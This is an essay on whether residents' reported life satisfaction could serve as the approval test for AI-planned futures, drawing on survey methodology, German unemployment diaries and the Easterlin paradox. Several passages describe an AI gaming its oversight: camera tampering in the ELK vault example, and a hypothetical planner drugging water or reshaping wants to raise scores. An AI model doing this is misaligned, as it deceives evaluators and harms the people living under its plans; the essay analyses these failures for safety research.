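# Reported life satisfaction as a test for approving AI-planned futures

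## What the surveys ask and how a score could approve a plan

Life satisfaction is a person's own rating of how their life is going, usually from 0 to 10. National statistics offices ask for it in household surveys. Governments use the averages to follow the effects of a pandemic or a rise in prices, and sometimes to help decide how to spend public money. Life satisfaction matters to AI safety, the study of how to keep AI systems from causing harm, because people may one day have to accept or reject an AI system's plans without being able to judge them on their merits. Asking whether the people living under a plan would say they were satisfied is a tempting way to decide, because anyone can understand the question.

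### The planner and the people with the veto

Eric Drexler's essay *The Open Agency Model* describes how AI systems and people might divide the work. Some systems, the planners, generate many alternative plans. Others criticise and compare the plans, people guide the choice, and further systems carry out the chosen plan in small, monitored steps. Drexler prefers this arrangement to a single agent that both plans and acts, because people can see the plans and reject any that are poorly explained.

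A veto only helps if people can judge the plan, though. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, consider what happens when people can no longer follow it. In their example, an AI system guards a diamond in a vault full of sensors and machinery. A prediction model takes in camera footage and a candidate sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show afterwards. People rate the predicted footage, another model learns to imitate their ratings, and a search procedure looks for action sequences that would rate highly. Nobody has to understand the actions. A sequence that swaps the diamond for a fake, or tampers with the camera, can therefore produce the same footage as one that stops the thief, and earn the same rating. Christiano and colleagues want a model that honestly answers questions about what the camera misses, but in 2021 they had not found a training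 method guaranteed to produce one.

A plan for a whole society is harder to judge than whether a diamond is still in its vault, which is a plain fact. Even with a perfectly accurate forecast of daily life in 2080, evaluators might not know what to make of it, because the institutions, technology and manners would be strange to them. They would therefore look for some part of the forecast that they did understand, and the residents' own satisfaction is an obvious candidate. Like the camera in the vault, the satisfaction score would then serve as the approval signal, meaning the measurement or forecast that people use to accept or reject the plan.

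*What failure looks like* (Christiano, 2019) lists reported life satisfaction among goals that are easy to measure but differ from what people want. It contrasts improving someone's reported life satisfaction with actually helping them live a good life, and reducing reported crimes with preventing crime. Christiano argues that trial and error works on anything that shows up quickly in a number, and that machine learning makes trial and error far more powerful by searching over huge numbers of strategies. Goals that need understanding gain less from machine learning, so the gap between the two kinds of goals widens. Christiano gives the direction of this effect but doesn't estimate how much reported satisfaction and good lives differ in practice, which is largely an empirical question. The question is fairly pressing, since *Position* (2026) suggests that studies of language models use established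 wellbeing scales and that developers follow up days or weeks later with users who opt in, at first to evaluate the models and, where the follow-up measures prove valid, to train them. *Optimising for Flourishing* (2026) proposes flourishing metrics as success criteria for AI.

### Why this number and not another

Life satisfaction questions are appealing partly because they are quick to answer. The Happier Lives Institute's *The measurement of wellbeing* estimates that a single question takes about 30 seconds. The day reconstruction method, in which people divide yesterday into episodes and rate how they felt in each, takes about 40 minutes.

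The data also exist already. The OECD (2025), an organisation of mostly rich countries, reports in its updated guidelines on measuring wellbeing that by 2023 close to 90% of its members had a life satisfaction question in a nationally representative household survey, and over 80% repeated it every year. In 2013, when the first edition came out, few members collected such data in their official statistics. The Gallup World Poll covers much of the rest of the world, and typically reaches more than 100,000 people in over 140 countries a year, according to Our World in Data's *Self-reported life satisfaction* (2026). Anyone forecasting the score under a new plan would have a lot of past data to learn from.

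For AI-planned futures, however, the main attraction of an overall rating is probably that evaluators do not need to know in advance what will matter. A planner may offer people better health and less say over their work, or longer lives and weaker families. An overall rating lets the people who live with these trade-offs weigh them. The OECD makes a related point about ordinary policy, that these measures are well suited to picking up the combined effect of events in several parts of life. The Happier Lives Institute goes further. Although it is hard to agree on what wellbeing is, the institute argues that once people do, whether curing a disease or relieving poverty raises wellbeing more is a question of fact, which survey data can answer better than intuition.

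### The wording

The OECD (2025) recommends this question: "Overall, how satisfied are you with life as a whole these days?" Respondents answer on a scale from 0, "not at all satisfied", to 10, "completely satisfied". The OECD recommends using this question if a survey has room for only one about wellbeing. The question is meant to elicit a considered judgement rather than a report of the respondent's mood.

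The life satisfaction question should come near the start of the interview and never straight after questions about health or household finances, because respondents may take those topics as a cue to how they should answer. People also give higher answers over the phone than face to face, and lower ones on the web, though the web gap may be small. So the score can change a little even when people's lives haven't. A rule such as "approve any plan that scores 7.5" would also have to fix the wording, question order and interview mode, or whoever runs the survey would have some room to choose the result.

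The other common question is the Cantril ladder, which the World Happiness Report uses to rank countries. Respondents imagine a ladder with steps from 0 to 10. The top stands for "the best possible life for you" and the bottom for "the worst possible life for you". The interviewer then asks, in the wording that the blog Exploring the Problem Space reprints, on which step "would you say you personally feel you stand at this time". Here each respondent supplies both ends of the scale, so a person who cannot picture anything much better than their present life may put themselves near the top of a rather short ladder. (Researchers use the word rescaling for any change in what the numbers mean to the people giving them.)

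The ladder and life satisfaction questions both ask for an overall judgement, and both are called measures of life evaluation. The Happier Lives Institute cites a correlation of 0.75 between country averages on the two questions, across more than 90 countries. That is high by the standards of social science, but a plan could still pass on one question and fail on the other.

Surveys can also measure experienced affect, which is how good or bad a person feels from moment to moment. In the OECD questions, respondents rate how much of the previous day they felt happy, worried, calm or sad, from 0 (not at all) to 10 (all of the time). That day may have been unusual for any one person, so the guidelines recommend at least 2,000 respondents and preferably 5,000. Affect and life evaluation tend to rise and fall together, but they have different causes. In the research that the Happier Lives Institute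 summarises, life evaluation rises with education and with income, even among the well-off, and is the same on Mondays as on Saturdays. Affect is not correlated with education, changes over the week, and improves with income only up to a threshold. The institute regards happiness, in the sense of affect, as the thing to measure, but recommends life satisfaction as a stand-in because there is so much more data on it.

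The many answers also have to be combined into one verdict. The obvious way is to take the mean. Suppose that under one plan 90 people in 100 answer 8 and the other ten answer 2, while under another plan everybody answers 7. Judged by the mean, the first plan is better, at 7.4 against 7.0, even though it leaves ten people miserable. The OECD asks statistics offices to publish the share of people who answer 4 or lower alongside the mean, which would reveal those ten people.

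### Whether the answers carry information

A good deal of evidence indicates that life satisfaction scores are informative, even though people come up with them in 30 seconds. When researchers ask the same people the same question again within two weeks, the two sets of answers correlate at between 0.5 and 0.7, according to the Happier Lives Institute. Single answers are therefore noisy. Averaging over thousands of people cancels out random noise, but not an error that everyone shares. The answers are also related to other measures of well-being in the ways we would expect. Healthier people report more satisfaction, and so do people whose friends rate them as happy. Unemployment lowers the score a lot. In one Finnish study, low scores predicted suicide 20 years later, after the researchers had allowed for other risk factors.

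The most systematic test comes from Kaiser and Oswald (2022), in *The scientific value of numerical measures of human feelings*. They reasoned that nobody can check a feeling directly, but that people who dislike their situation tend to leave it. They used about 700,000 observations from annual surveys of the same people in Germany, the United Kingdom and Australia. They tested whether people's satisfaction with their home, partner, job or health in one year predicted whether they would move house, separate, change jobs or go into hospital by the next. For comparison, they tried to predict the same events from income, employment, marital status, education, region and other facts.

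The single number predicted better than the bundle in 9 of the 12 comparisons, though mostly by small margins. For house moves in Germany, the number accounted for 9.1% of the variation and the bundle for 8.9%. The gap was wider for job changes in Britain, at 4.4% and 2.0%. It is surprising that one made-up number did about as well as a whole set of hard facts. The relationship was also close to a straight line, with each step down the scale adding roughly the same amount to the chance of leaving. This matters for averaging scores, which treats the step from 4 to 5 as equal to the step from 8 to 9.

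Only some of this would carry over to a future that an AI system had planned. Kaiser and Oswald tested satisfaction with parts of life in three rich countries, and they say that nobody knows whether the pattern holds in poorer ones. Their check also relies on people being free to leave, because it tests whether low satisfaction predicts that they will. If a plan leaves residents nowhere else to go, the best outside test of their answers is lost. The data also come from societies in which nobody was searching through millions of possible arrangements for the one with the highest score. A score that is a good guide to people's lives under those conditions can become a poor one once a powerful system selects for it.

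### Before the plan and after it

The score can enter the decision at two points. The first is before anyone carries out the plan, when a model can forecast what the residents would answer and evaluators can turn down a plan with a low forecast without losing much. The OECD guidelines forbid proxy answers, in which one household member responds for another. A forecast is also a proxy answer, because a model's output stands in for the answers of residents who may not exist yet.

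Once the plan is in force, interviewers can ask the residents directly. These answers are real, but they arrive late. The guidelines recommend asking the core questions at least once a year, and some statistics offices have managed every quarter, so a plan would run for months before the first results. By then it may have closed an industry, emptied a region or irreversibly handed control of something important to a system, and a score of 3 would come too late to prevent the mistake. Drexler's small steps help only if people can undo each step and the harm shows up in the survey answers before the next step begins, so this approach would still miss harms that appear more slowly.

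Of the two, only the forecast is available while evaluators can still reject the plan. But it predicts what residents will say after the plan has shaped them, so if the plan makes them easy to please, even a perfect forecast will show a high score. To guard against that, today's evaluators would have to judge the predicted life by their own standards, and they turned to the score because they could not do so.

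### Four ways for a bad plan to pass

A high score supports a plan only to the extent that a worse plan would have scored lower. Say that good plans pass the test 80% of the time and bad ones 20%. A pass then multiplies the odds that the plan is good by four, and evaluators who began at fifty-fifty end at 80%. If bad plans also pass 80% of the time, a pass is worth nothing. There are four ways in which bad plans might come to pass more often:

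1. The number misstates how satisfied people are. Residents of a model town hear that low scores will cost the town its funding, and people who feel like a 5 answer 9.
2. People are satisfied, but their lives are still not good. A man rates his life 9 and means it, unaware that the friends who write to him every day are chatbots.
3. The survey leaves out the people whom the plan harms. A city scores 8.5 after moving its toxic waste to a valley where no interviewer goes.
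4. The plan changes the respondents so that they approve. A planner puts a drug in the water that makes people content with whatever they have, and the scores climb while everything else stays as it was.

Survey researchers can guard against misstated answers by interviewing people in private and ordering questions neutrally. They can also widen a sample that leaves people out, although this is difficult. The OECD recommendations are for late adolescents and adults, and the ban on proxy answers means that small children get no score. The dead get no score either, so a plan that shortened the lives of its unhappiest residents would raise the average.

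Better surveys would not help with the man with the chatbot friends or the town with the drug in its water, because everyone in both cases is answering honestly. Whether the man's life is good depends on what a good life is, and people disagree about that. In the town, by contrast, the drug would have raised the scores whatever else the plan contained, so the scores are no longer evidence about the rest of the plan. Schools and therapists change what people approve of all the time, so doing this is not always wrong. Evaluators would need to know how the change came about, which a score from 0 to 10 does not show.

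On the question of what makes a life good for the person living it, *Life satisfaction and its discontents* (2025) lists the three theories that philosophers, following Derek Parfit, usually treat as the serious options:

- Hedonism: wellbeing is a positive balance of pleasant over unpleasant experience.
- Desire theories: wellbeing is getting what one wants.
- Objective list theories: wellbeing consists of several goods, such as knowledge, love and friendship, and perhaps pleasure and satisfied desires too.

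A hedonist would say that the man is doing well for as long as the messages cheer him up. A desire theorist would ask whether he wants friends or only messages. On most objective list theories, he is missing something important whatever he wants. Philosophers have discussed the life satisfaction theory less. It says that wellbeing consists in being satisfied with one's life. If that theory is right, nobody who is satisfied can be badly off, so the man is fine. But it also implies that the drug in the water makes the whole town better off, which many people would count against the theory.

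## Unemployed Germans: dissatisfied with life, content with the day

Hedonists and life satisfaction theorists can disagree even about ordinary people. In 2008, Knabe, Rätzel and colleagues interviewed Germans who worked full-time and Germans who had been out of work for at least a year. *Dissatisfied with Life, but Having a Good Day* (2009) reports that the unemployed were far less satisfied with their lives, but that their days felt about as good as those of people with jobs. Anyone deciding which group was better off would get a different answer depending on whether they asked people about their lives or their days.

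### How to reconstruct a day

The most direct way to find out how people feel is to interrupt them. In experience sampling, participants carry a device that prompts them several times a day to record what they are doing and how they feel. This is expensive and tiresome, and it tends to miss short events. Kahneman and colleagues (2004), in *A Survey Method for Characterizing Daily Life Experience*, therefore proposed the day reconstruction method, which tries to recover the same information from memory a day later. They tried it on 1,018 employed women in Texas and analysed the answers of the 909 who had worked on the day in question. It goes as follows:

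1. Respondents think of yesterday as a series of scenes in a film. They give each scene, or episode, a short name and write down roughly when it began and ended. The women in Texas listed 14 episodes on average, each about an hour long.
2. For each episode, they report what they were doing, where they were and who was with them.
3. They rate how strongly they felt each of 12 things during the episode, such as happy, worried or tired, from 0 (not at all) to 6 (very much).
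4. Researchers combine the ratings into a figure for the whole day, in which long episodes count for more than short ones.

Respondents should finish the diary before they see the questions about feelings, because otherwise they might choose episodes to suit those questions. The *DRM Documentation* (2004) recommends putting the two parts in separate envelopes.

People rate activities differently when they are asked about particular episodes. When asked in general terms which activities they enjoy, they rank time with their children at the top. In the Texan diaries, looking after children ranked only just above housework, working and commuting. Kahneman and colleagues suggest that people answer the general question from a belief that they enjoy their children, whereas their diary entries reflect how the children behaved the night before.

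There are two common ways to sum up a day. Net affect is the average rating of the good feelings minus the average rating of the bad ones, weighted by how long each episode lasted. The U-index (the U stands for "unpleasant" or "undesirable") is the share of waking time in which a person's strongest feeling was a bad one. Suppose a woman is awake for 16 hours and rates two good and two bad feelings from 0 to 10:

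| Episode | Hours | Happy | Relaxed | Stressed | Annoyed | Net affect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Work | 8 | 5 | 3 | 6 | 2 | 4 − 4 = 0 |
| Dinner with friends | 4 | 8 | 8 | 1 | 1 | 8 − 1 = 7 |
| Television | 4 | 5 | 7 | 1 | 1 | 6 − 1 = 5 |

Work takes up half of her day and the other two episodes a quarter each, so her net affect is 0.5 × 0 + 0.25 × 7 + 0.25 × 5 = 3. A plain average of the three episodes would be 4, which is too high because the worst episode was the longest. Her strongest feeling was a bad one only at work, with stress at 6 and happiness at 5, so her U-index is 0.5.

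The U-index is attractive because people only need to rank their own feelings. Someone who never rates a feeling above 4 gets the same result as someone who uses the whole scale, provided they put their feelings in the same order. But the index discards a lot of information. If the woman had rated her stress at 5 instead of 6, her U-index would have dropped from 0.5 to 0, while her net affect would only have risen from 3 to 3.25. Knabe and colleagues also report an objection from the economist George Loewenstein that the result depends on which words are on the list. If the survey replaced "happy" with "ecstatic", people would give that feeling lower ratings, and more of their time would count as unpleasant although nobody felt any worse. Krueger, Kahneman and colleagues (2009) answer critics in *Rejoinder* partly by pointing out that they never meant the index to cover every aspect of wellbeing.

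Researchers have not fully settled how closely the diaries match real-time reports. Kahneman and colleagues compared their results with an earlier experience sampling study and found very similar patterns over the day. In both, tiredness fell during the morning and rose again later. Most people would guess that tiredness rises steadily, so the women were probably remembering their day rather than guessing. But the two studies used different people. *A Direct Comparison of the Day Reconstruction Method and the Experience Sampling Method* describes two studies that applied both methods to the same moments. The methods agreed well on how people feel on average in a given situation, but poorly on how one person's feelings changed from moment to moment. The studies also found some preliminary evidence that people filling in diaries rely on how pleasant they expect a situation to be. This could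 matter a good deal for work, which many people expect to be unpleasant. *Just how miserable is work?*, a meta-analysis of feelings at work and outside it, starts from the hypothesis that people rate work more favorably in real-time reports than in diaries.

### The German survey

In a study published in the *Economic Journal* in 2010, Knabe and colleagues used a version of this method in Berlin and the Magdeburg region. They had usable interviews with 366 full-time employees and 348 long-term unemployed people who were eligible for a means-tested benefit. For each episode, respondents rated four good and four bad feelings from 0 to 10, and also how satisfied they had been. Questions about their lives in general came last.

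| Measure | Employed | Unemployed |
|---|---|---|
| Life satisfaction, 0 to 10 | 7.11 | 4.58 |
| Net affect | 4.23 | 4.24 |
| U-index | 0.15 | 0.17 |
| Average satisfaction during episodes, 0 to 10 | 7.23 | 7.04 |

A gap of two and a half points in life satisfaction is huge. The differences in the other three rows are small enough to be due to chance.

The two groups differed in many ways besides having a job. The employed had over three times the household income, and 55% of them had degrees, compared with 14% of the unemployed. Once Knabe and colleagues adjust for income, education, health, age and other factors, the gap in life satisfaction halves to about 1.2 points. On weekdays, the unemployed score about 0.7 higher on net affect. The adjusted comparison may not be fairer, since losing income is a large part of what is bad about losing a job, but the two measures give different results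 with or without these adjustments.

The unemployed enjoyed almost every activity except looking after children less than employed people did, so their contentment with the day does not mean they had stopped minding unemployment. Their net affect was 5.0 during meals, against 6.2 for the employed, and 4.4 while watching television, against 5.3. Knabe and colleagues call this lower enjoyment the saddening effect. It agrees with an earlier study by Krueger and Mueller, who found more sadness, stress and pain among the unemployed during similar activities.

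The unemployed felt worse than employed people during activities outside work, but not having to spend time at work made up for it. Employed people reported a net affect of 2.7 while working, lower than during anything else in their day, and they worked almost six hours a day on average, including days off. The unemployed spent nearly twice as long with other people and watched an extra hour of television. They also did more housework and spent time looking for jobs, the activity they enjoyed least. Knabe and colleagues calculate that if employed people kept their timetable but felt like the unemployed in everything outside work, their net affect would fall by 0.45. Switching to the timetable of the unemployed would then add 0.46.

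Suppose the woman in the example loses her job, and dinner and television each feel a point worse, at 6 and 4. She used to spend eight hours at work, rated 0, and now spends them on housework and job applications, rated 1. Her net affect is 0.5 × 1 + 0.25 × 6 + 0.25 × 4 = 3, the same as before, although she enjoys her friends less and wishes she had a job.

Sundays provide a test of this explanation, because most employed people are also free then. If the explanation is right, the unemployed should have lower net affect than the employed on Sundays, and they did, at 4.7 against 5.6. I would not put much weight on this, since only 120 respondents described a Sunday and the gap was not statistically significant after the usual adjustments.

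Knabe and colleagues think the unemployed are dissatisfied with their lives because they get used to unemployment in their daily routine but do not lower their aspirations, so they still judge their lives by a standard that includes having a job. Kahneman and colleagues similarly suggest that people asked about their lives as a whole are reminded of circumstances they rarely think about during the day. In the Texan data, household income had a correlation of 0.20 with life satisfaction but only 0.05 with net affect. Divorced women were slightly less satisfied with their lives than married women but had slightly better days.

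The exact numbers are open to doubt. Interviewers recruited the unemployed at job centres and interviewed some of them on the spot, which is not a neutral place to ask an unemployed person about their life. Only about 15% of those they approached took part, and people in a very bad state may have been less likely to agree. The survey also took place at a single point in time, so it cannot separate the effects of unemployment from whatever made these people more likely to be unemployed. And if diaries make work look worse than it feels, the comparison favours the unemployed. Employed people spent about 36% of their waking hours working, so if the diaries understated their net affect at work by one point, their true average for the day would be 0.36 higher. That would produce a modest gap in affect, much smaller than the gap in life satisfaction.

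### Later evidence on life without paid work

The British findings are mostly similar. In *Time Use, Unemployment, and Well-Being* (2021), Hoang and Knabe used a nationally representative survey from 2014 and 2015. They again found that working was among the least enjoyable parts of the day and that the unemployed spent more time on things they liked, but they found no clear sign of a saddening effect. An earlier working paper with the same title had reported, from the same survey, that the unemployed enjoyed most activities less, so this part of the German explanation seems to depend on how one analyses the data. In a summary for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, Hoang and Knabe conclude that most unemployed people seem able to enjoy their days but suffer when asked to reflect on their lives. Knabe worked on both the German and the British studies, so they are not entirely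 independent.

In *Work, Wellbeing, and Choice* (2026), Chan, Bales and colleagues at Google DeepMind review what is known about people without jobs, with a view to a future in which AI does much of the work. They find strong evidence that unemployment lowers life satisfaction and damages mental health, including evidence from mass layoffs, in which workers lose their jobs through no fault of their own. They say more tentatively that daily feelings often hold steady. The main text cites only one study for this and explains it with Knabe and colleagues' own time-composition effect, so the review adds little new support.

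Other groups without jobs do much better. Over 90% of American retirees are satisfied with their lives, and about 70% of people go through retirement with little change in wellbeing. The exceptions are mostly people who felt forced to retire, whose wellbeing falls much as it does in unemployment. Chan and colleagues therefore argue that choice matters more than work itself. They also report that unemployed people can become happier when they reach retirement age, even if their income and routine stay the same. In those cases, all that has changed is that nobody expects them to have a job any more.

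The German figures are a poor forecast for a world in which hardly anyone works. The unemployed in Berlin lived among people with jobs and had less money than their neighbours. If everyone were out of work and well provided for, the expectation that adults should have jobs might fade, and this might close much of the gap in life satisfaction. Chan and colleagues expect such norms to persist in the short term, especially if some people lose their jobs to AI and others keep them.

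Some of the harm would not show up clearly in either measure. In a Danish study that Chan and colleagues cite, people who lost their jobs when a plant closed were 79% more likely to die in that year, and still 11% more likely 20 years later. People who die are no longer surveyed. Retirement also speeds up the decline of memory and other mental abilities, which a contented retiree might not notice or mind.

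### A plan without jobs

Suppose a planner proposes a society in which machines do all the work, and evaluators reject any plan under which people would score lower than they do now. If the forecast looked like the German results, the plan would fail by two and a half points on life satisfaction and barely pass on net affect. When the evaluators choose which question to use, they therefore decide, knowingly or not, whether they care more about how people judge their lives or how their lives feel from hour to hour.

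The case for measuring affect is that people spend their lives in episodes and only rarely answer surveys about them. If the unemployed are miserable mainly when an interviewer reminds them that they are unemployed, their answers may reflect the interview more than their daily lives. But people also seem to want more from life than pleasant days. Chan and colleagues report that 85% to 89% of lottery winners in American and Swedish studies kept working, though many could presumably have afforded to stop. If work is as unpleasant as the diaries suggest, these people were giving up better days for something else, such as status or a sense of purpose.

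Evaluators could require a plan to pass on both measures. This would stop anyone who favours a plan from picking only the measure it passes, but it would also give the planner a reason to change what people want. The unemployed Germans scored badly on life satisfaction because they still wanted jobs. A planner could raise their score by finding them jobs or by getting them to stop wanting jobs, and if it were searching for high scores, it would favour whichever was easier.

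### Same people, different wording

Evaluators who prefer an overall judgement of life still have to choose between the life satisfaction question and the Cantril ladder. *Are international happiness rankings reliable?* (2025) compares answers to the two questions in the Gallup World Poll, the World Values Survey and the Global Flourishing Study, a newer survey of 22 countries. It ranks countries by their average answer to each question in each survey, then calculates how closely the rankings correlate. A correlation of 1 means the rankings are identical, and 0 means they are unrelated.

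| Comparison | Rank correlation | Countries |
|---|---|---|
| Ladder and life satisfaction, both in Gallup | 0.94 | 22 |
| Ladder, Gallup and Flourishing Study | 0.80 | 21 |
| Life satisfaction, World Values Survey and Gallup | 0.69 | 74 |
| Ladder and life satisfaction, both in Flourishing Study | 0.59 | 22 |
| Life satisfaction, World Values Survey and Flourishing Study | 0.56 | 21 |
| Life satisfaction, Gallup and Flourishing Study | 0.23 | 17 |

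Oddly, the lowest figure comes from asking nearly the same question in two different surveys. Gallup asked it between 2007 and 2010, and the Flourishing Study asked it in 2023. Some countries may really have changed in between, but this is unlikely to explain most of the disagreement, because country averages on Gallup's ladder have been quite stable over the years. The surveys also placed the question differently. Gallup put it near the end of the interview, just before questions about income, while the Flourishing Study put it soon after the ladder and told people to keep the ladder in mind. That might be expected to bring people's answers to the question and the ladder closer together, but they agreed less than in Gallup.

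Egypt is the most extreme case. In the Flourishing Study, it ranks near the top on life satisfaction and near the bottom on the ladder. Its averages on the two questions are 2.7 points apart, although the same people answered both within minutes. Egyptians on every step of the ladder most often answered 10 on life satisfaction. Tanzanians who put themselves on the bottom step most often answered 0 on life satisfaction, but nearly half as many answered 10. Some of them may have been answering more or less at random. In Japan and the English-speaking countries, most people gave the same or similar answers to both questions.

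The wording itself probably matters too. Nilsson and colleagues found in 2024 that the ladder makes people think of power and wealth. If so, a plan that made everyone rich but lonely might score higher on the ladder than on the life satisfaction question. But this explains little of why the two questions disagree so much more in some countries than in others, and nobody has yet found a simple explanation for that.

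The findings are more encouraging about what raises or lowers the score within a country. The 2025 comparison also estimates how 15 facts about people's lives, such as income, marriage and exercise, relate to their answers in each of the 22 countries. The results are much the same for both questions, even in Egypt, and unemployment has a very large negative effect on both. It would therefore be safer to compare a plan's forecast with the present score, using the same question in the same survey and country, than to set a fixed pass mark such as 7.5. Even that comparison assumes that people living under the plan would use the numbers as people do today.

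## The United States, 1959 to 2008: richer, with nearly the same answers

American surveys from 1959 and 2008 give some reason to doubt that reported life satisfaction is a reliable test of a planned future. In 1959, Hadley Cantril's team put his ladder question to about 1,500 Americans, whose answers averaged 6.58. In 2008, Gallup put it to about 1,000 Americans, whose answers averaged 7.28. Between the two surveys, income per head almost tripled after inflation, life expectancy rose by about eight years, and the share of people with a high school education went from 45% to 86%. Evaluators in 1959 who had to approve or reject the America of 2008 by its ladder score would have seen a gain of 0.7 points, and could not have told whether Americans had become hardly more satisfied or stricter about what counts as a 7.

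### The Easterlin paradox

The economist Richard Easterlin described this pattern in 1974, and economists now call it the Easterlin paradox. In many countries, the average answer hardly changes over decades of growth. This is a paradox because, at any one time, richer people report more satisfaction than poorer people in the same country, and people in richer countries report more than people in poorer ones, so we would expect satisfaction to rise as a country grows richer.

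Easterlin later pointed out a second oddity. People in nearly every age group say their lives are better now than in the past and expect them to be better still in the future. If most people's lives keep improving, the average answer should rise over time, but it doesn't.

Some economists deny that the answers are flat. Stevenson and Wolfers argued in 2008 that satisfaction rises with national income. In Japan, which Easterlin had used as an example, the wording of the survey questions changed several times, and satisfaction rose with income while the wording stayed the same. Our World in Data accepts this argument and adds that economic growth in the United States did little for the typical American. Easterlin and O'Connor reply that the critics rely on periods of about ten years, in which a country may get richer and more satisfied just because it is coming out of a recession, and that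 this tells us little about the long run. The reply is reasonable in general, but the Japanese data cover about 50 years. Researchers also disagree about which countries fit the pattern. *Scaling the Easterlin Paradox* (Harrison, 2025) counts China among the countries with flat answers, while *Is It Possible to Raise National Happiness?* (Prati and Senik, 2026) treats China as an exception, along with Central and Eastern Europe.

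The American gain of 0.7 points is doubtful. In the Gallup polls from 1959 to 1989, the average stayed between 6.42 and 6.81. It was 7.10 in 1998. A new series of surveys began at 6.96 in 2001 and had fallen to 6.67 by 2005. The average then jumped to 7.18 in 2006, when the source changed to the Gallup World Poll. Prati and Senik find no clear trend within any of the three series. Because a change of survey can move the average by itself, the true rise may be close to zero.

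### Harder to please, or harder markers

Suppose a woman in 1959 lives with her family in a small house and answers 7. In 2008 her daughter has a bigger house, better medicine and a longer life ahead of her, and also answers 7. Easterlin would explain this by hedonic adaptation, or the hedonic treadmill: the daughter takes these improvements for granted and is about as satisfied as her mother was. Another possible explanation is rescaling, in which the daughter is more satisfied than her mother but has seen how good a life can be, so she reserves the top of the ladder for something better.

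Prati and Senik write the difference as two formulas:

- Adaptation: LS = f(h(c, s))
- Rescaling: LS = f(h(c), s)

Here c stands for a person's circumstances, such as their income, and s for the standards they judge those circumstances by. Latent satisfaction, h, is how satisfied they are. The reporting function, f, turns h into LS, the number they give the interviewer. Under adaptation, standards affect satisfaction itself, so people who come to expect more become less satisfied with the same house. Under rescaling, they are as satisfied with the house as before but report a lower number.

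The standards could come from a person's own past, since people get used to what they have, or from comparison with their neighbours. If Americans care about being richer than other Americans, growth that raises everyone's income equally doesn't improve their relative position. Either kind of standard would keep average reported satisfaction flat, and either could affect how satisfied people are or only the score they give.

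We cannot tell from the answers alone which formula is right. Suppose a country starts at 7, and its circumstances and standards both rise by one point. Under adaptation, latent satisfaction is 7 + 1 − 1 = 7, and people answer 7. Under rescaling, latent satisfaction is 7 + 1 = 8, but people mark one point more strictly and again answer 7. Because both formulas lead to the same answer, more years of such answers would not show whether anyone was better off.

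Daniel Kahneman, one of the psychologists who developed the day reconstruction method, at first expected adaptation to be the explanation. In 2009 he concluded that people in different countries do not adapt to their level of prosperity. If they did, people in rich countries should report no more satisfaction than people in poor ones, but they report a good deal more. This counts against complete adaptation but does not rule out partial adaptation.

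### How a scale stretches or shifts

To say how far the marking has changed, one needs a fixed unit. Prati and Senik use the steps of the 1959 ladder and work out the rest as follows:

1. In 1959, the worst possible life counts as 0 and the best possible life as 10.
2. Some years later, people's ideas of both have changed. The worst life they now have in mind would have scored k on the 1959 ladder, and the best life might have scored 12, if the ladder had gone that high.
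3. The new ladder still has only ten steps between the worst and the best, so each step is worth d = (best − worst)/10 of the old ones.
4. A person whose latent satisfaction is h, in 1959 units, stands h − k above the bottom. Dividing by the size of a step gives the number they report:

LS = (h − k)/d

If k is 0 and d is 1, the scale has not changed and people report h itself. Suppose the bottom stays fixed but the scale stretches by 10%, because people can imagine a better life than before. Then someone with latent satisfaction of 8 reports 8/1.1, or about 7.3. If instead both ends shift up by 2 points, the same person reports 8 − 2 = 6, although their satisfaction has not changed in either case.

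The formula assumes that people space the steps evenly. Some evidence for this comes from other scales. In a 1988 experiment, people asked to say at which ages adults count as young, middle-aged or old divided the lifespan into roughly equal parts. But a lifespan has an agreed length, so it is easier to divide than the distance between misery and bliss.

### Correcting the American scores

For any one year, the survey supplies LS, and h, k and d are all unknown. But Cantril and Gallup also asked the same people a second question, about the step on which they stood five years ago. Prati and Senik assume that people remember how satisfied they were and express it on today's ladder. If R is the remembered score, then R = (past h − k)/d. Subtracting this from the formula for LS and rearranging gives

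h = past h + d × (LS − R)

The shift, k, lowers both answers by the same amount, so it cancels when we subtract one from the other. Latent satisfaction therefore rises by the difference between the two answers, multiplied by the size of a step.

In 1964, Americans rated their present lives 6.81 on average and their lives five years earlier 5.92. But the Americans whom Cantril's team interviewed in 1959 had rated their lives 6.58 at the time. Prati and Senik attribute 0.12 of this 0.66-point gap to faulty memory and the other 0.54 to stricter rating standards. If the whole scale had shifted up by 0.54, the 1964 average would equal 6.81 + 0.54 = 7.35 on the 1959 scale. If the scale had stretched from a fixed bottom, each 1964 step would equal 6.58/(5.92 + 0.12) = 1.09 steps on the 1959 scale, and the 1964 average would equal 6.81 × 1.09 = 7.42.

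Prati and Senik repeat this for each five-year period up to 2008. The table gives some of the results, with income in constant dollars and the last two columns in steps of the 1959 ladder.

| Period | Income per head | Average answer | Latent satisfaction if the scale stretched | Latent satisfaction if the scale shifted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1959–63 | $18,600 | 6.6 | 6.6 | 6.6 |
| 1969–73 | $24,900 | 6.5 | 8.4 | 8.1 |
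| 1979–83 | $29,900 | 6.6 | 10.8 | 9.6 |
| 1989–93 | $37,500 | 6.5 | 12.2 | 10.5 |
| 1999–2003 | $46,600 | 6.9 | 16.2 | 12.3 |
| 2004–08 | $50,800 | 7.1 | 17.2 | 12.7 |

If the scale stretched, the average American in the last period would have answered 17.2 on the 1959 ladder, about two and a half times the original score. If it shifted, latent satisfaction roughly doubled. The shifting estimate can be checked by hand. In successive surveys, Americans said they were better off than five years before, by an average of 0.74 points. Subtracting 0.12 each time for faulty memory and adding up the remainders over nine periods gives about six points. The changes of survey around 2000 and 2006 matter little because people rated the present and the past in the same interview, and whatever raised one rating probably raised the other.

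These numbers may be too large to believe. In the stretching version, each step of the 2008 ladder is worth 2.42 steps of the 1959 ladder, so an American who answered 4 in 2008 would have been almost as satisfied as one who answered 10 in 1959 (4 × 2.42 = 9.7). The shifting version gives nearly the same result (4 + 5.57 = 9.57). It also implies that the worst possible life people had in mind in 2008 was only a point worse than the average life in 1959. Many people who answer 4 are struggling, and it is hard to believe that they are almost as satisfied as the most satisfied Americans of 1959.

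Prati and Senik's correction assumes that nobody adapts at all, while taking the raw answers at face value assumes that nobody rescales. They call both assumptions implausibly extreme and think the truth probably lies in between.

They also tried to estimate the stretch and the shift together, from how widely the answers spread out. This put the last period at 18.5, but the result depends heavily on how much people's memory errors vary, which is mostly guesswork for a gap of five years. With half the assumed variance, the estimated stretch disappeared in most periods, and in several the scale shrank.

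### Whether people remember how they felt

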